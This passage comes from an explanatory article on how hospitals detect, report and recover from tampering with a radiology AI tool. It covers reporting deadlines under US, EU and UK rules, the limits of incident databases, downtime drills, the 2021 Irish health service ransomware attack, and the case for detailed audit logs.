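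To close the case, the governance group records the timeline, the probable cause, its confidence in that cause and the outcome for each patient. It also expands the reference set to include X-rays from every scanner and configures the log server to alert staff whenever someone changes a setting outside scheduled work. With this alert, the hospital could have caught the original change on the first morning.

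### Who must be told, and by when

The hospital should tell the manufacturer on the first day, because other hospitals may be using the same support password. Reporting deadlines vary by law, and most start when the organisation becomes aware of the problem.

| Place | Who reports what to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Hospital reports a device-related death to the FDA and manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
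| | Manufacturer reports a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction to the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if it must act urgently |
| | Hospital reports a breach of patient data to patients and, if it affects 500 or more people, to the health department | 60 days |
| European Union | Manufacturer reports a serious incident to the device authority | 15 days, 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration, 2 for a serious public health threat |
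| | Hospital covered by NIS2 reports a significant incident to the cybersecurity authority | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report within a month |
| | Hospital reports a personal data breach to the data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |
| United Kingdom | Manufacturer reports a serious incident in Great Britain to the MHRA | The same 15, 10 and 2 days |
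| | Hospital reports an adverse incident to the MHRA | As soon as possible |
| | Hospital reports a personal data breach to the Information Commissioner, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |

The AI Act will add to the EU's rules in 2028. A hospital that identifies a serious incident will have to inform the manufacturer immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the hospital has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it will also have to stop using the tool. Manufacturers of high-risk AI will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or less for the most serious cases. However, the European Commission's *Article 73* limits this duty for medical devices to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, since the MDR already covers injuries. For example, an attack that made a tool miss more disease in women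 might qualify as discrimination.

These duties vary widely. In the example case, a US hospital might have no legal duty to report the seven missed cases to anyone if none of the patients died or suffered a serious injury. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists recommends reporting any event that caused or almost caused an injury, or affected a diagnosis or treatment, so delayed treatment would be enough reason to report. Hospitals can use the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme as well as their own incident system, and they should do so whether or not the vendor is involved.

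The shortest deadlines expire long before the investigation ends. Whitfill estimates that the forensic work alone may take at least a week after a major cyberattack. The hospital therefore has to send a first report that separates what it knows from what it suspects, and correct it later. The AI Act explicitly allows incomplete first reports. Because lawmakers are revising several of these rules, the legal team should check the deadlines whenever it reviews the response plan.

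### Why tampering may never appear in incident databases

A tampered result usually looks like an ordinary error. If a tampered model caused one extra miss a year at each of ten hospitals like the one in the example, those ten cases would be hidden among about 500 ordinary misses. A typical report might record that the AI missed a pneumothorax and the radiologist found it. Someone reading that report later could not tell whether tampering had caused the miss.

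To tell the difference, an analyst would need the hashes of the model and settings, a comparison of the image with the scanner's copy, and a clean model's output. Incident reports seldom include any of these, and by the time someone asks for them, the scanner and the platform may have deleted their copies. Hospitals can put the hashes and test results in the free-text part of a report, which takes little extra work if the platform already logs them.

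Some tampering may not count as a device incident. In draft guidance on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) quotes the MDR's definition of an incident, which begins with any "malfunction or deterioration in the characteristics or performance of a device". If an attacker erases a pneumothorax from an X-ray and the tool correctly reports that the image shows none, the tool has arguably not malfunctioned. The hospital might report a network breach, but that report would go to a different authority and might not mention a diagnosis.

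Hospitals can spot a pattern of errors more easily if they talk to each other. The Royal College encourages departments to discuss AI errors at learning meetings, share audit findings and use its registry to find other trusts with the same tool. Calling another hospital that uses the same version might be more useful than searching a national database.

### Downtime plans and drills

The example hospital could manage without its AI tool, but a larger attack might also disable PACS and the RIS. In August 2025, the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine endorsed a white paper led by Po-Hao Chen on cyberattacks. AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* reports that the paper recommends a response team, an incident command team and a technology response team. Their work includes dealing with police and insurers, assessing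 the extent of the attack and checking whether the backups are usable.

In RSNA's *Radiology Departments Can Prevent and Respond to Cyberattacks*, Chen recommends having a paper or low-tech substitute for every task, from booking an appointment to releasing the images. An ACR Bulletin article describes a ransomware plan with three phases: the first 48 hours, the next three weeks, and the longer work of rebuilding systems and matching images and reports to patients' records. *Ransomware Recovery and Imaging Operations* estimates that rebuilding and matching each take weeks or months. Whitfill, a co-author of the white paper, advises hospitals to decide beforehand which clinical systems to restore first. *When all computers shut down*, an account of a ransomware attack on a general hospital, found that restoring patient records, laboratory systems and imaging mattered most.

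The white paper calls for regular simulations led by a group of "downtime champions", according to Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity*. Most such exercises assume that the systems have stopped. Tampering needs a different drill because the systems still appear to work, and someone has to decide to stop trusting them. At two in the morning, the hospital could give staff the monthly figures from scanner 3 and measure how long they take to hide the tool's results, stop the scanner from deleting images and reach the lead radiologist. Even in well-run responses, people are commonly told late. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that during the worldwide CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, staff at the US provider ECU Health noticed failing devices at about 1:30 a.m., but IT leaders heard only hours later.

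The 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service shows how long recovery can take. The service shut down its IT systems nationwide on 14 May. The attackers handed over a decryption key within a week, yet restoring almost all the servers and applications took about four months. Official estimates put the direct cost at around €100 million, with several hundred million more for later security improvements. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* reports that help from the private sector allowed radiotherapy to restart quickly for emergency and other high-priority patients.

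The Irish attackers locked systems and stole data. There is no evidence that they altered any scans, but they were inside the network for eight weeks before anyone stopped them, which would have been enough time to do so. After a similar attack, a hospital should check a sample of its stored images against logged hashes or signatures before it lets AI tools use the archive again. If the example hospital lost its tool for four months, about 165 patients with a pneumothorax would go without an early warning.

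### Objections to keeping detailed logs

Logs create a privacy risk because they link patients to examinations, findings and dates, and show how individual radiologists work. A thief might find them easier to use than the archive. The hospital can reduce the risk by using coded examination numbers instead of names, storing the key to those codes separately and deleting entries on schedule. It should also agree with staff that managers won't use the logs to rank radiologists by speed. With these limits, the remaining privacy risk seems smaller than the risk of being unable to find patients harmed by an attack.

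The cost of storage is a weaker objection. At 2 kilobytes per result, the example hospital's 50,000 X-rays would add about 100 megabytes a year. If each X-ray also produced 100 access events of 1 kilobyte, those would add 5 gigabytes. A second copy of every image would take perhaps 750 gigabytes, at 15 megabytes each, but the hash makes this unnecessary if PACS still has the original. Security products that charge by the volume of data they analyse can raise costs, so the hospital might send them only logins, updates and changes to settings.

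The most serious objection is that nobody reads the logs. In Ireland, about six weeks before the shutdown, antivirus software on the first infected computer detected tools that attackers commonly use. The health service had set the software to monitor rather than block, and nobody acted in time. At the example hospital, the threshold change was in the log for 30 days before anyone looked. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that mid-sized companies usually have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems, or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

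Hospitals can choose a few events that should almost never happen, such as a settings change outside scheduled work, and alert a named person each time one occurs, rather than asking staff to read thousands of log entries. They can also test whether the rest of the log is usable. Every three months, the PACS manager could pick one AI result from the previous year and try to reconstruct it within an hour, including the image, model, settings and radiologist's response. If anything is missing, the hospital can fix the log before having to use it in a real investigation.
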